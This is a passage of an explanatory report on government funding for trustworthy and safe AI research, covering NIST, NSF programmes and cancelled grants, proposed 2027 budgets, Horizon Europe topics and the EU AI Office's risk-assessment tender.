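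H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. An amendment would have authorised $100 million, but its sponsor withdrew it. A later proposal would reportedly authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

These proposals are authorisations, so none of them would provide any money. Another bill, H.R. 8516, would require NIST's director to establish the institute "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

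The level in H.R. 9363 is also lower than the administration's request for 2027. Under House rules, members can object when a spending bill exceeds an authorised amount, though the House often waives those objections. An authorisation of $20 million could therefore help the institute's supporters defend an increase from $11 million but make $27 million slightly harder to reach.

The institute's legal status may matter more than the size of its budget. The commerce secretary created it without a specific law, so a later secretary could rename it, change its work or close it relatively easily. A law setting out its duties would limit that freedom, but Congress could still give it too little money to carry them out.

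### The other $45 million

NIST spends the rest of its AI money on guidelines, benchmarks, technical standards and research on how to measure what AI systems do. Much of this work is relevant to present harms. The best-known product is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published for organisations in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

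Suppose a city wants software to decide which rented homes its inspectors visit first. The city governs the system by naming the official who answers for it and giving someone the power to switch it off. It maps the risks by working out whom the software affects and how it might fail. Software that learns from past complaints, for instance, may miss the homes of tenants who are afraid to complain. The city measures the problem by inspecting a random sample of homes and checking whether the software misses dangerous homes more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. It manages the risk by deciding how to respond to the results, such as by adding random inspections, correcting the data or abandoning the software.

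The framework doesn't tell the city how large a difference between neighbourhoods is acceptable, and nobody enforces it. Its value depends partly on research that gives organisations reliable ways to measure, such as NIST's work on face recognition. In 2019 NIST researchers tested algorithms from many developers on millions of photographs and counted how often each one wrongly matched two different people. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Other algorithms had much smaller differences, which showed that developers could reduce the problem.

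But not all of the $45 million counts as research on present harms. NIST also wants its standards to help American companies sell AI and to strengthen national security. It describes its AI consortium as focusing on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on measurement and evaluation. Separately, NIST is paying MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to run AI centres, one of which aims to make American manufacturing more productive. The centres show how broadly NIST understands AI research, though its announcement does not identify the budget that pays for them.

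The $45 million also excludes some relevant work. NIST had a separate $88.0 million for cybersecurity and privacy in 2026, and part of that research concerns AI. Adding the whole sum would be a mistake, because most computer security has little to do with AI. The $45 million is best treated as a rough figure for NIST's general AI research, of which an unknown but probably large part is dual-purpose.

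### New names and changed work

NIST had formed a consortium of nearly 300 organisations to help develop guidelines and standards. In March 2025, three months before the institute was first renamed, WIRED reported that a new agreement for consortium members had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected them to contribute. NIST instead asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". An earlier version of the agreement had encouraged them to find and correct discrimination related to characteristics such as race, gender and age.

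In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. The new mission put more weight on American competitiveness and on examining foreign systems. The institute continued its tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, so its work on frontier risk changed less than the new name implied. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and urged Congress to give the institute enough resources and authority.

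In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. This affected the part of NIST's AI work most closely connected with present harms. The change required no cut in funding, because the staff who wrote the framework could also revise it.

The institute was renamed a second time in 2026, when "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in its name. NIST's budget slides from June still used the earlier name. The budget submission already said the extra money was for AI innovation, global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Some of that work is useful for safety. For example, American companies that use a Chinese model may learn from a test that it is easy to manipulate. Comparing how fast the US and China are advancing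 is closer to economic intelligence.

The institute also lost its leadership in 2026 and halted publication, though NIST's news list for the year includes a set of practices, issued under the institute's newest name, for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced systems. Outside researchers, companies and other governments can use only the results they see. Staff may also have continued to test models and share results privately with companies or security agencies. The halt in publishing did not change the 2026 appropriation, which was already law.

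NIST's staffing figures show the same problem on a larger scale. Excluding projects chosen by members of Congress, its research account received $857.2 million in both 2024 and 2025, but its budget documents list 2,650 full-time-equivalent staff for 2024 and 2,218 for 2025, a fall of 16%. Part of the difference may arise because the 2024 figure comes from an enacted budget and the 2025 figure is actual staffing, but NIST plainly had far fewer people for the same appropriation.

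NIST had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million. It planned to use leftover money to help raise its commitments by 83% in 2026, to $70.0 million, while its AI appropriation from Congress grew by only 10%. These sums cover all of NIST's AI work, so they do not show how much the institute itself spent.

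## National Science Foundation money for trustworthy and fair AI

NSF spends more than ten times as much on AI as NIST does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal 2026, puts the total for 2024 at $635.65 million. The chapter divides that sum among NSF's directorates, the departments that cover broad fields such as biology and engineering, but has no line for trustworthy AI. Calculating that figure requires adding up separate programmes and grants.

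### How the money reaches a subject

Congress lets NSF choose most of the subjects it funds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Congress generally funds six broad accounts, the largest of which is for research, and only sometimes adds instructions about particular programmes. NSF's directorates then divide the research money among their fields.

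Money for a subject is easiest to trace when NSF publishes a solicitation for it with a stated budget. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, NSF told applicants to begin every project title with "SLES", so anyone can find the winning projects in its public list of awards. But the number of awards can exceed the number of projects, because universities that work together may each submit their own part of a proposal.

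NSF also funds AI research institutes through large awards to groups of universities. The awards are easy to find but hard to break down by subject. For example, an institute for AI in farming may spend some of its money on forecasts that farmers can check for themselves, but its total budget doesn't show how much.

Much of the remaining research depends on ordinary grants. Suppose a professor wins a grant from NSF's regular machine learning programme to develop a way to explain why a model flagged a chest X-ray. A search of grant summaries for "trustworthy" will miss the project if the professor wrote "interpretable" instead. The same search may pick up a project on faster chips because its summary mentions trustworthy systems as a hoped-for benefit. Adding search terms finds more relevant grants but also more irrelevant ones.

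The labelled programmes also leave out some research on trustworthy AI. In its 2021 call for Fairness in AI, NSF sent researchers who worked mainly on differential privacy to another programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. (Differential privacy adds measured random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether they include a particular person's data.) Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded research on defending AI against attackers. Privacy and security are among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so the total for the labelled programmes is a minimum for NSF's spending on trustworthy AI.

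### Fairness in AI

NSF ran a program called Fairness in AI with Amazon. Henry Kautz, who led the NSF division in charge, said each partner intended to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*. NSF's share would average about $3.3 million a year. The agency chose a first group of projects in 2020 and a second in 2021, and expected to choose a third in 2022. The second group included projects on bias in hiring, on the fair use of AI in medicine, and on education, criminal justice and human services.

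The call for the last group had a deadline of 3 August 2021 and a budget of $7.6 million for 10 to 12 projects. Each project could receive between $600,000 and $1 million for up to three years. Since 12 minimum awards would have cost $7.2 million, most winners could expect an amount near the bottom of the range. NSF required a lead researcher with expertise in computer science, but its social science directorate helped to run the programme.

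The social scientists were there because "fair" has several mathematical definitions, and software can satisfy one while failing another. Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B would default. The software produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
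| Flagged people who would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who would repay | 10 | 4 |
| All people who would repay | 50 | 80 |

The software treats the two groups alike on two tests. In each group, 80% of the people it flags would default, and it flags 80% of those who would default. But it flags 20% of the reliable borrowers in group A and only 5% of those in group B, so a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan. It also fails the test of statistical parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group.

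Better software of the same kind could make fewer mistakes in both groups. But if the default rates differ and the two 80% figures stay as they are, those numbers determine how many reliable borrowers the software flags in each group, so the gap remains. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a loan, and the answer may differ for a cancer test or a bail decision. The 2021 call invited proofs that certain definitions of fairness conflict, as well as methods for detecting bias while a system is in use.

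Amazon had an interest in this research because it sells AI systems. It took no part in choosing the winners, although Nextgov reported that it offered them advice. NSF's control of the selection protected individual projects from Amazon's preferences, but it protected the choice of subject less, since Amazon would presumably not have paid for a programme it considered harmful to its business.

According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the award budgets on NSF's website include only the agency's share, because Amazon paid its share separately. A project that received $400,000 from each partner would therefore be listed as a $400,000 award, which is the correct figure for public spending but only half of the project's total funding.

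### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF opened a programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked charitable funders. The partners planned to award $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Each round was to support up to five smaller projects, of at most $800,000 each over three years, and up to four larger ones, of at most $1.5 million each over four years. Funding all nine projects at these limits would use the full $10 million.

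A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a part that has learned from data, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps doctors choose a treatment. Developers usually test the learned part on a fixed set of examples and report how often it is right. NSF considered this too weak for systems that can hurt people, and asked for "end-to-end" safety guarantees, which apply to the whole system.

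The difference matters for a hospital delivery robot, for example. Suppose its camera software spots people correctly in 99.9% of images. At ten images a second, the software still makes about 36 mistakes an hour. If the mistakes are scattered, the robot can rely on the image from a tenth of a second earlier and nobody gets hurt. But with the same accuracy score, the robot may hit a person in a wheelchair if the mistakes all occur as that person comes round a corner.

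Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety would mean for their system and why it mattered. For the robot, it might mean never touching a person while moving faster than a slow walk. Applicants also had to state the conditions under which the system would meet this safety requirement, such as lit corridors and working brakes. They needed an at least partly automatic method for measuring how far the system met the requirement, perhaps by calculating the robot's stopping distance in thousands of generated situations, and they had to check that method in simulations, prototypes or real systems. NSF would return any proposal for a larger project that did not include experiments on a real system.

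As in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. For example, a robot whose designers assumed dry floors could fail on a wet one. To limit this weakness, NSF asked for realistic but suitably pessimistic test conditions, and for ways to notice unexpected hazards once a system was in use. Because checking every possible input may be impossible, it accepted rigorous analysis backed by experiments instead of requiring a mathematical proof.

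NSF also ruled out proposals that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. Without this rule, almost any project to improve a model could have qualified for funding.

The first competition funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, slightly more projects and money than the partners had planned. About half concern robots, vehicles, power grids and similar equipment. A Princeton team, for example, is building a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia create rare but realistic traffic situations to find out where self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent the same failures.

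Only two of the descriptions are clearly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard are looking for checks that would keep systems such as ChatGPT behaving as intended. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois is developing ways to assess and enforce limits on what AI generates, and hopes its work will also help prevent discrimination. Safety is harder to define for a chatbot than for a robot, because the harm may depend on who reads an answer and what they do with it.

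The programme serves two purposes. Its call listed criminal justice and finance among the areas of use, and "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent. Systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal are a central concern in research on loss of control. But in 2023 a grant for safer robots was still quite different from a test of the most capable models.

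The second and last deadline was 16 January 2024. If the partners kept to their total of $20 million, they had $9.1 million left for that competition. Public money was only part of the $20 million, and NSF gave the cost of the first awards as one sum, without dividing it among the three partners.

### The institute for trustworthy AI

In 2023 NSF and its partners announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. They described the whole investment as promoting ethical and trustworthy AI, among other aims (Scientific Computing World, *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes*). But only one institute focuses mainly on trustworthy AI. Two of the others work on education, and the rest work on cybersecurity, farming and forestry, the brain, and decisions in emergencies.

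The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, studies what makes people trust an AI system, whether current technical remedies deserve that trust, and which policies can keep systems trustworthy. Its researchers also want to involve communities that have had little say in how companies build AI. Before a city builds an AI system to allocate housing support, for example, it might ask tenants to help decide which factors the system should use. This takes longer than testing a finished product, but it can reveal objections that an accuracy test would miss, such as tenants' unwillingness to share medical records.

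The seven institutes received an average of $20 million each. If TRAILS received the average and its award lasts five years, as is usual for these institutes, it gets about $4 million a year. NIST pays part of this, so adding the full amount to NIST's own AI budget could count some money twice. The $140 million also includes money from the Department of Agriculture, which funds the farming institute, and from IBM, which contributes to the one on cybersecurity.

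Another NSF programme, Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies, opened in 2024 with several charitable foundations as partners. It covers biotechnology and disaster prevention as well as AI, so its full budget would overstate NSF's support for responsible AI even without the foundations' money.

The table gives yearly amounts for the three programmes that are mainly about trustworthy AI. The amount for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is based on the assumption that the partners spent the full $20 million on grants lasting three to four years.

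| Programme | Total | Who paid | Rough annual sum | New proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | About $20m over three years | NSF and Amazon, about half each | $3.3m from NSF | Closed, with a last deadline in August 2021 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m in two rounds | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $5.0m to $6.7m from all partners | Closed, with a last deadline in January 2024 |
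| TRAILS | About $20m, if it received the average | NSF and NIST | $4.0m from both | None, as it is a single award |

If all three had been running at full strength in 2024, they would have cost between $12 million and $14 million, about 2% of NSF's AI total for that year. The true share for trustworthy AI must be higher because this figure excludes ordinary grants, but calculating it would require reading and sorting thousands of them.

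NSF still plans to support AI institutes, but under its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the new ones would work on AI for science and on combining AI with quantum computing. Researchers who want to study fairness can still apply for ordinary grants, but they would compete with proposals for every other kind of AI research.

### The grants that NSF ended in 2025

In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that it considered out of line with its priorities. It named misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion among the subjects affected. Research on bias in AI was also at risk, because it usually compares how software treats people of different races, sexes or ages.

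NSF had previously encouraged applicants to write about these subjects. In its 2021 call for Fairness in AI, it asked for technology that people of different ages, genders, incomes and "sociocultural identities" would accept. It also strongly encouraged researchers to include plans for bringing a wider range of people into computing. In 2025, a passage written in response to that request could put a grant at risk.

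The Fairness in AI programme probably had little funding left to cut, because a three-year grant that began in early 2022 would have ended by early 2025 unless NSF had extended it. Newer projects were at greater risk, as were ordinary grants for misinformation research, which had never had the protection of a joint programme with a large company.

Estimates of the damage from cancelled grants depend on whether they count each grant's original value or only the unspent money. Suppose NSF ended a $900,000 grant after the university had spent $600,000. A list of cancelled grants at their original value would count all $900,000, although the cancellation saved the government only $300,000. Yet the smaller figure could understate the harm, because a three-year study of how people react to false news may be of little use if it stops after two years.

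Researchers and states challenged the cancellations in court. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers while their case continued. In August, a federal judge in New York denied a similar request from a group of states.

### What NSF counts as AI

NSF's AI total rose to $965.18 million in its plan for 2025, 52% more than in 2024. Congress had not provided an increase of that size, since it kept agencies on a continuing resolution for the whole year. NSF may have moved money from other subjects or counted more of its existing projects as AI. For instance, a grant for using machine learning to design a new alloy could belong under AI or advanced materials, and NSF warns that its figures for different subjects may overlap. The AI total covers education and computing facilities as well as research.

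This makes the 2027 request hard to judge. The administration asked for $655.23 million for AI, the same as its 2026 request. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports a 32% cut, which is correct relative to 2025, but the request is also 3% above the 2024 level. If most of the 2025 jump came from relabeling old projects, the proposed cut to actual AI research may be much smaller than 32%.

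An increase in total AI spending could also come with less research on trustworthy AI. The 2026 request would have raised AI spending slightly above its 2024 level while cutting the computer science directorate's part of it from $342.18 million to $284.54 million. Biology's part would have grown from $20 million to $50 million, and the geosciences' part from about $2 million to $24 million. Biologists mostly use AI as a tool, for example to predict the shape of a protein, while computer scientists are more likely to study why a model fails or how to explain its output.

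NSF's lists of research topics suggest which parts of trustworthy AI it would favor. For 2026 it listed "explainability and robustness" in AI-based decisions, and for 2027 "interpretability, control and robustness". Fairness is on neither list. Interpretability, the ability to work out how a model reaches its output, is useful against both present harms and frontier risk, while control is more relevant to frontier risk. NSF could still fund a good proposal on bias, but the lists do not encourage its staff to seek one.

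### The budget for 2027

The disagreement over NSF's total budget matters more to AI researchers than any of these programmes. Congress provided $8.75 billion for 2026, slightly less than the $9.1 billion that FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* gives for 2025. The proposals for 2027 differ widely.

| Proposal for 2027 | NSF's budget | Change from 2026 | Social science directorate |
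|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $3.96bn | Down 55% | Close it |
| House bill | $7.0bn | Down 20% | No position |
| Senate draft | About $8.83bn | Up 1% | Keep it |

The request excludes a further $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. Including that money would make the cut look smaller but would not increase funding for university grants.

Under the request, NSF would make 2,900 competitive awards in 2027, compared with 7,400 in 2025. Universities submitted about 38,000 proposals in 2025 and roughly one in five succeeded. If they submitted as many in 2027, about one in 13 would succeed. Senate Democrats had expected the 2026 budget to support 10,000 new awards, according to a summary quoted by FedScoop.

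Other computer science research would lose more than AI. The White House (2026) estimated that the computer science directorate would commit $346 million in 2027, down from $945 million in 2025 and about $1,004 million in 2026. If the directorate still spent $284.54 million on AI, as in the 2026 request, AI would take 82% of its budget. That would leave little for networks, software, computer security and the study of how people use computers, all of which AI systems depend on.

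The House bill is milder. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists, shows the main research account falling by 10.3%, from $7,176.5 million to $6,440.1 million. But that account would also have to pay for science education, which had its own $938.3 million in 2026. Adding that money to the 2026 figure makes the fall about 21%.

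Funding for AI would probably be cut less than funding for other subjects under the House bill, because the committee's report directs NSF to give priority to AI and quantum computing. The report also encourages NSF to support research on AI's effects on society. But it does not mention the administration's plan to close the social science directorate, whose researchers would do much of that work.

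Closing the directorate would remove little of the money that NSF labels as AI. The directorate accounted for $12.42 million of it in 2024, about 2%. But its staff know which researchers can tell whether a judge follows a risk score or ignores it, and computer scientists rarely have that training. NSF says it would move grants that fit the administration's priorities, such as those in behavioural and cognitive science, to other parts of the agency. It gives no such assurance for sociology or political science.

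The directorate is already shrinking. The White House expected it to commit $154 million in 2026, down from $222 million in 2025. In its report, the Senate committee rejects the closure and complains that the administration has ignored earlier limits on cuts to directorates, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation campaigns against the cuts, but the more neutral *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) also describes the Senate's proposal as a modest increase.

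Even a large appropriation would not guarantee more grants. Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend money. In response, the Senate's draft specifies when NSF must publish its funding opportunities. That could matter for a subject such as fairness in AI, where the easiest way to reduce spending is to publish no new call for proposals.

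The White House budget office has also proposed a rule that would give political appointees authority over individual research grants, which NSF now awards on the advice of independent experts. Kovac reports in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* that Congress put the change on hold until at least December 2026. The Senate's full-year bills would neither repeal the rule nor explicitly pause it. If Congress passed them in that form, appointees could gain the power to reject a study of biased software that expert reviewers had ranked first.

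## European Union and British research programmes on trustworthy AI

In 2025, while NSF was ending grants for research on discrimination and misinformation, European teams were using European Union grants to build tools that find bias in AI. The grants came from Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe* (2024) puts the programme's budget for all research fields at €95.5 billion, or about €13.6 billion a year. Like NSF, the programme has no single budget line for trustworthy AI.

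### How a Horizon Europe call works

Horizon Europe's work programmes group research into clusters such as health or "Digital, Industry and Space". Each cluster has several calls, each with several topics. Researchers apply to a topic, which has its own budget and describes a problem and the results the Commission hopes for.

In 2021 the European Commission opened a call for "human-centred and ethical" technology in the digital cluster of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The *Horizon Europe* work programme for that cluster allocates €206 million to the call, divided among 24 topics and an expected 44 projects. The amount is indicative and depends partly on the EU's annual budget.

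For each topic the Commission also estimates a suitable grant size. A topic with €36 million and grants of around €4 million should produce nine projects. Applicants may ask for more or less than the estimate, so the number of projects can differ.

The total budget for a call is larger than its research budget because the same table lists three types of grant. Research and innovation actions pay for new knowledge or technology, and innovation actions pay for bringing a technology closer to use. Coordination and support actions pay for networks, standards or training, and may involve little research.

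Most applicants form a consortium, a team of at least three independent organisations from different countries. One of them coordinates the project and distributes the other partners' shares of the grant. Outside experts score each proposal on its scientific quality, its likely effects and the quality of the team's plan for carrying it out. The Commission then usually funds the proposals that reach a minimum score, starting with the highest-ranked, until the money runs out.

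Several years can pass between the announcement of funding and the end of a project. Applications to the 2021 call were due by 21 October of that year, and projects on bias began in November 2022. One was due to run until 2026, five years after the funding appeared in a work programme.

### From a call on bias to two projects

One of the 24 topics had €10 million for research on gender, race and other biases in AI. The Commission expected to fund three projects with €3.0 million to €3.5 million each.

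According to *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)* on CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research projects, applicants could study software that makes decisions about people, recommendation systems, or surveillance software such as face recognition. They had to develop ways to measure and reduce bias, test models on different groups of people, and train AI developers to prevent bias. The Commission also wanted people from marginalised groups to help design the systems.

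EU funders rate a technology's maturity on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system in normal use. Projects on bias had to reach at least level 5 or 6, which means showing that a tool works in realistic conditions outside the laboratory, so a mathematical paper on definitions of fairness would not have been enough.

AEQUITAS, a three-year project coordinated from Bologna, won one of the grants. According to CORDIS's *Experimentation playground to assess and repair bias on AI*, its researchers are building a controlled environment where developers can look for and try to repair bias in a system. They begin with artificial data because they can decide in advance what is unfair about it.

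To test software that ranks job applicants, a developer could create 1,000 artificial applicants, half of them women, and give both sexes the same range of skills. The developer could then lower the women's past performance ratings, as a prejudiced manager might have done. If the software ranks the women lower, it has reproduced the prejudice. The developer can give the ratings less weight and run the test again to see whether the gap closes. A gap between real men and women would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

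Artificial data contain only the biases that somebody thought to include, so AEQUITAS also tests its tools on real cases from health care, recruitment and work with disadvantaged groups.

The BIAS project focuses on employment. Its researchers study software that analyses text written by applicants or employees (Leiden University, 2022) and that managers may use to decide whom to interview, train or discipline. According to CORDIS's *Combating AI bias in the labour market*, BIAS is a four-year project that started at the same time as AEQUITAS.

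At the Commission's estimated grant size, AEQUITAS would receive €1.0 million to €1.2 million a year and BIAS up to €0.9 million. An equal split among AEQUITAS's 19 participants, including its coordinator, would give each €158,000 to €184,000 over three years, roughly enough for one junior researcher. The actual shares will vary, but a grant of this kind spreads money much more thinly than a safety institute does. In return, the team can include companies, social scientists and associations that defend minorities' rights, and can test its tools under several countries' laws.

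Spread over three to four years, the topic's whole budget comes to between €2.5 million and €3.3 million a year. That is close to the $3.3 million a year that NSF planned to spend on Fairness in AI.

### Topics about trustworthiness and topics that only mention it

Bias accounted for less than 5% of the 2021 call. Every project had to pay attention to openness and transparency, but many topics covered other subjects, such as virtual reality, digital identity or the use of art in designing technology. Counting the full €206 million as trustworthy-AI research would therefore greatly overstate the funding for it.

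One way to sort the topics is by how much of each would remain if the Commission dropped the requirement to make AI trustworthy. Almost nothing would remain of the topic on bias, while a project to build a larger language model could continue with few changes.

Many topics fall between these extremes. The largest in the 2021 call had €36 million for "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI". Applicants had to choose one of five research areas:

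- learning methods that increase the "intelligence" and autonomy of AI
- transparency, including explanations that users can understand
- AI that needs less data and energy
- AI that runs on small devices close to sensors
- AI that takes account of its effects on groups of people, including discrimination

The Commission promised to fund at least the three best proposals on learning methods and the best proposal in each of the other areas, provided they reached the minimum scores. That accounted for seven of the nine expected grants. Transparency was therefore likely to receive at least one grant of around €4 million and could receive at most three, or €12 million. Even if both remaining grants went to transparency or to effects on groups, those two areas would receive four grants worth €16 million in total, less than half of the "trustworthy AI" budget.

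Some of the projects on learning methods may also make AI more trustworthy, since the Commission asked for systems that were safer and more robust as well as more intelligent. CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI* also gives the topic a commercial purpose. It calls trustworthy AI "key for acceptance", so making AI trustworthy helps European companies sell it.

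The table covers the main topics and calls for which a budget is available. The amounts are the Commission's budgets before it chose the winners.

| Year | Subject | Budget | Is trustworthiness the main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gender, race and other biases in AI | €10m | Yes |
| 2021 | Robustness, energy efficiency and transparency | €36m | In part |
| 2021 | Coordination, standards and adoption of trustworthy AI and robotics | €13m | In part, and little of it is research |
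| 2024 | Human-friendly use of AI | €10m | Yes |
| 2024 | Explainable and robust AI, digital humanism, and technical standards | €22.5m for three topics | Mostly |
| 2024 | New data types and capabilities for large AI models | €50m | No |
| 2026 | Trustworthy AI services, data services and strategic autonomy | €221.8m | In part |

EuroAccess' *Beyond the horizon* describes a funding topic on human-friendly AI in the cluster for culture and society. Projects study the long-term effects of AI on people and receive grants of €2 million to €3 million each. The Commission can fund three to five of them.

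The other figures for 2024 come from Welcomeurope's *A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies*. The call had the same "human-centred and ethical" title as the 2021 call, but €50 million of its €72.5 million was for making large AI models more capable. That left at most €22.5 million for the other three topics. On DevelopmentAid's *Digital Humanism* page, the Commission reports that it received 23 proposals for one of these topics, putting people at the centre of digital change, and funded one.

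The Commission also continued to link trustworthiness with efficiency. Ideal-ist's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI* lists successors to the €36 million topic, including a 2023 topic on trustworthy AI that makes better use of data and a 2024 topic on technology for complying with rules. Research on either topic could protect people from faulty systems, but a company could also use it mainly to save money.

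The largest recent sum comes from the European Union, and it is also the hardest to break down by purpose. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) covers the programme's last two years, for which NIA, the nanotechnology industry's trade association, gives a total of €14 billion. In January 2026, the Commission opened two digital calls worth €307.3 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026). It allocated €221.8 million of this to trustworthy AI services, data services and Europe's "strategic autonomy", meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

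A presentation on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website, describes a 2026 funding topic under a similar heading. The topic funds open-source software that Europeans can use to run internet services without relying on foreign suppliers, which has little to do with research on whether AI systems are fair or safe.

On the strictest reading, only the two topics marked "yes" count, and together they had €20 million. Adding the topics from 2021 and 2024 that are mostly or partly about trustworthiness raises the total to €91.5 million. Adding the large-model topic and the 2026 call, because they come under headings that mention ethics or trust, raises it to €363.3 million, about 18 times the strictest total.

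All three totals leave out relevant work. Technion's *Horizon Europe WP 2021-2022, aggregation of all AI related calls* (2021) lists AI topics in the clusters for health, security, culture, climate and energy as well as the digital one. A hospital project may study whether its software works equally well for men and women, without a separate budget for that study. The totals also exclude the European Research Council, which has a separate work programme and funds basic research on subjects that scientists choose themselves. Its grants are as hard to sort by subject as NSF's ordinary grants.

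### The EU's money for frontier risk

None of the topics in the table is mainly about preventing severe harm from the most capable models. Research on explainable and robust AI may help, but the largest topic in the 2024 call funded work to extend what large models can do. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, does most of the EU's dedicated work on frontier risk.

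The AI Office is a regulator with a much wider job than UK AISI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including AI Safety, health, innovation and "AI for Societal Good", so counting the whole office as frontier-risk research would overstate how much of that research it does. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, more than 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity.

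The office has grown more slowly than the Commission intended. Half a year before the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom were working on the AI Act. He compared this with more than 150 staff at the UK institute. Henna Virkkunen (2025) wrote in *Answer for question E-001868/25* that the Commission aimed to have 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025. The later figure of just over 140 staff is about 60 short of that.

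Money is only part of the reason. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute but had trouble filling senior posts. The safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, about a year and a half after the office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) was again looking for technology specialists to work with the teams that enforce the Act.

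The Commission does not break down the office's costs by unit, but the staff numbers allow a rough estimate. If each of the safety unit's 40 staff costs €120,000 to €150,000 a year, including pension and overheads, together they cost €4.8 million to €6 million a year.

The office also buys research from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the value as €9,080,000, and MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the official announcement, rounds it to €9 million. The work has six parts, or lots:

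- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI
- software for testing AI agents

*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the lot on weapons at €1.8 million and the lot on cyberattacks at €2 million. That would leave €5.28 million for the other four lots.

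Unlike with a research grant, the European Commission specifies what it wants to receive in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance. The contractor for biological weapons, for example, must first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how someone might use a model to cause harm. One scenario might be a person with little training who asks a model why an experiment keeps failing. The contractor and the office then agree on a threshold for unacceptable risk, such as how much the model would have to improve that person's chance of success.

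Next, the contractor builds tests to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. It adds suitable public tests and writes a standard procedure so that results for different models are comparable. The office can also order more demanding work, such as an uplift study, in which some people attempt a safe version of the task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The difference between the two groups' results measures danger better than the model's score on a written exam.

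The new tests must be private to the Commission. This makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents university researchers from checking or reusing them. In this respect, the work bought through the tender is closer to an institute's internal work than to research funded by a Horizon Europe grant.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the group that won the lot on weapons, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* that it had won the sociotechnical lot. That lot and the one on manipulation could also produce results about present harms, so not all of the €9.08 million counts as funding for frontier risk.

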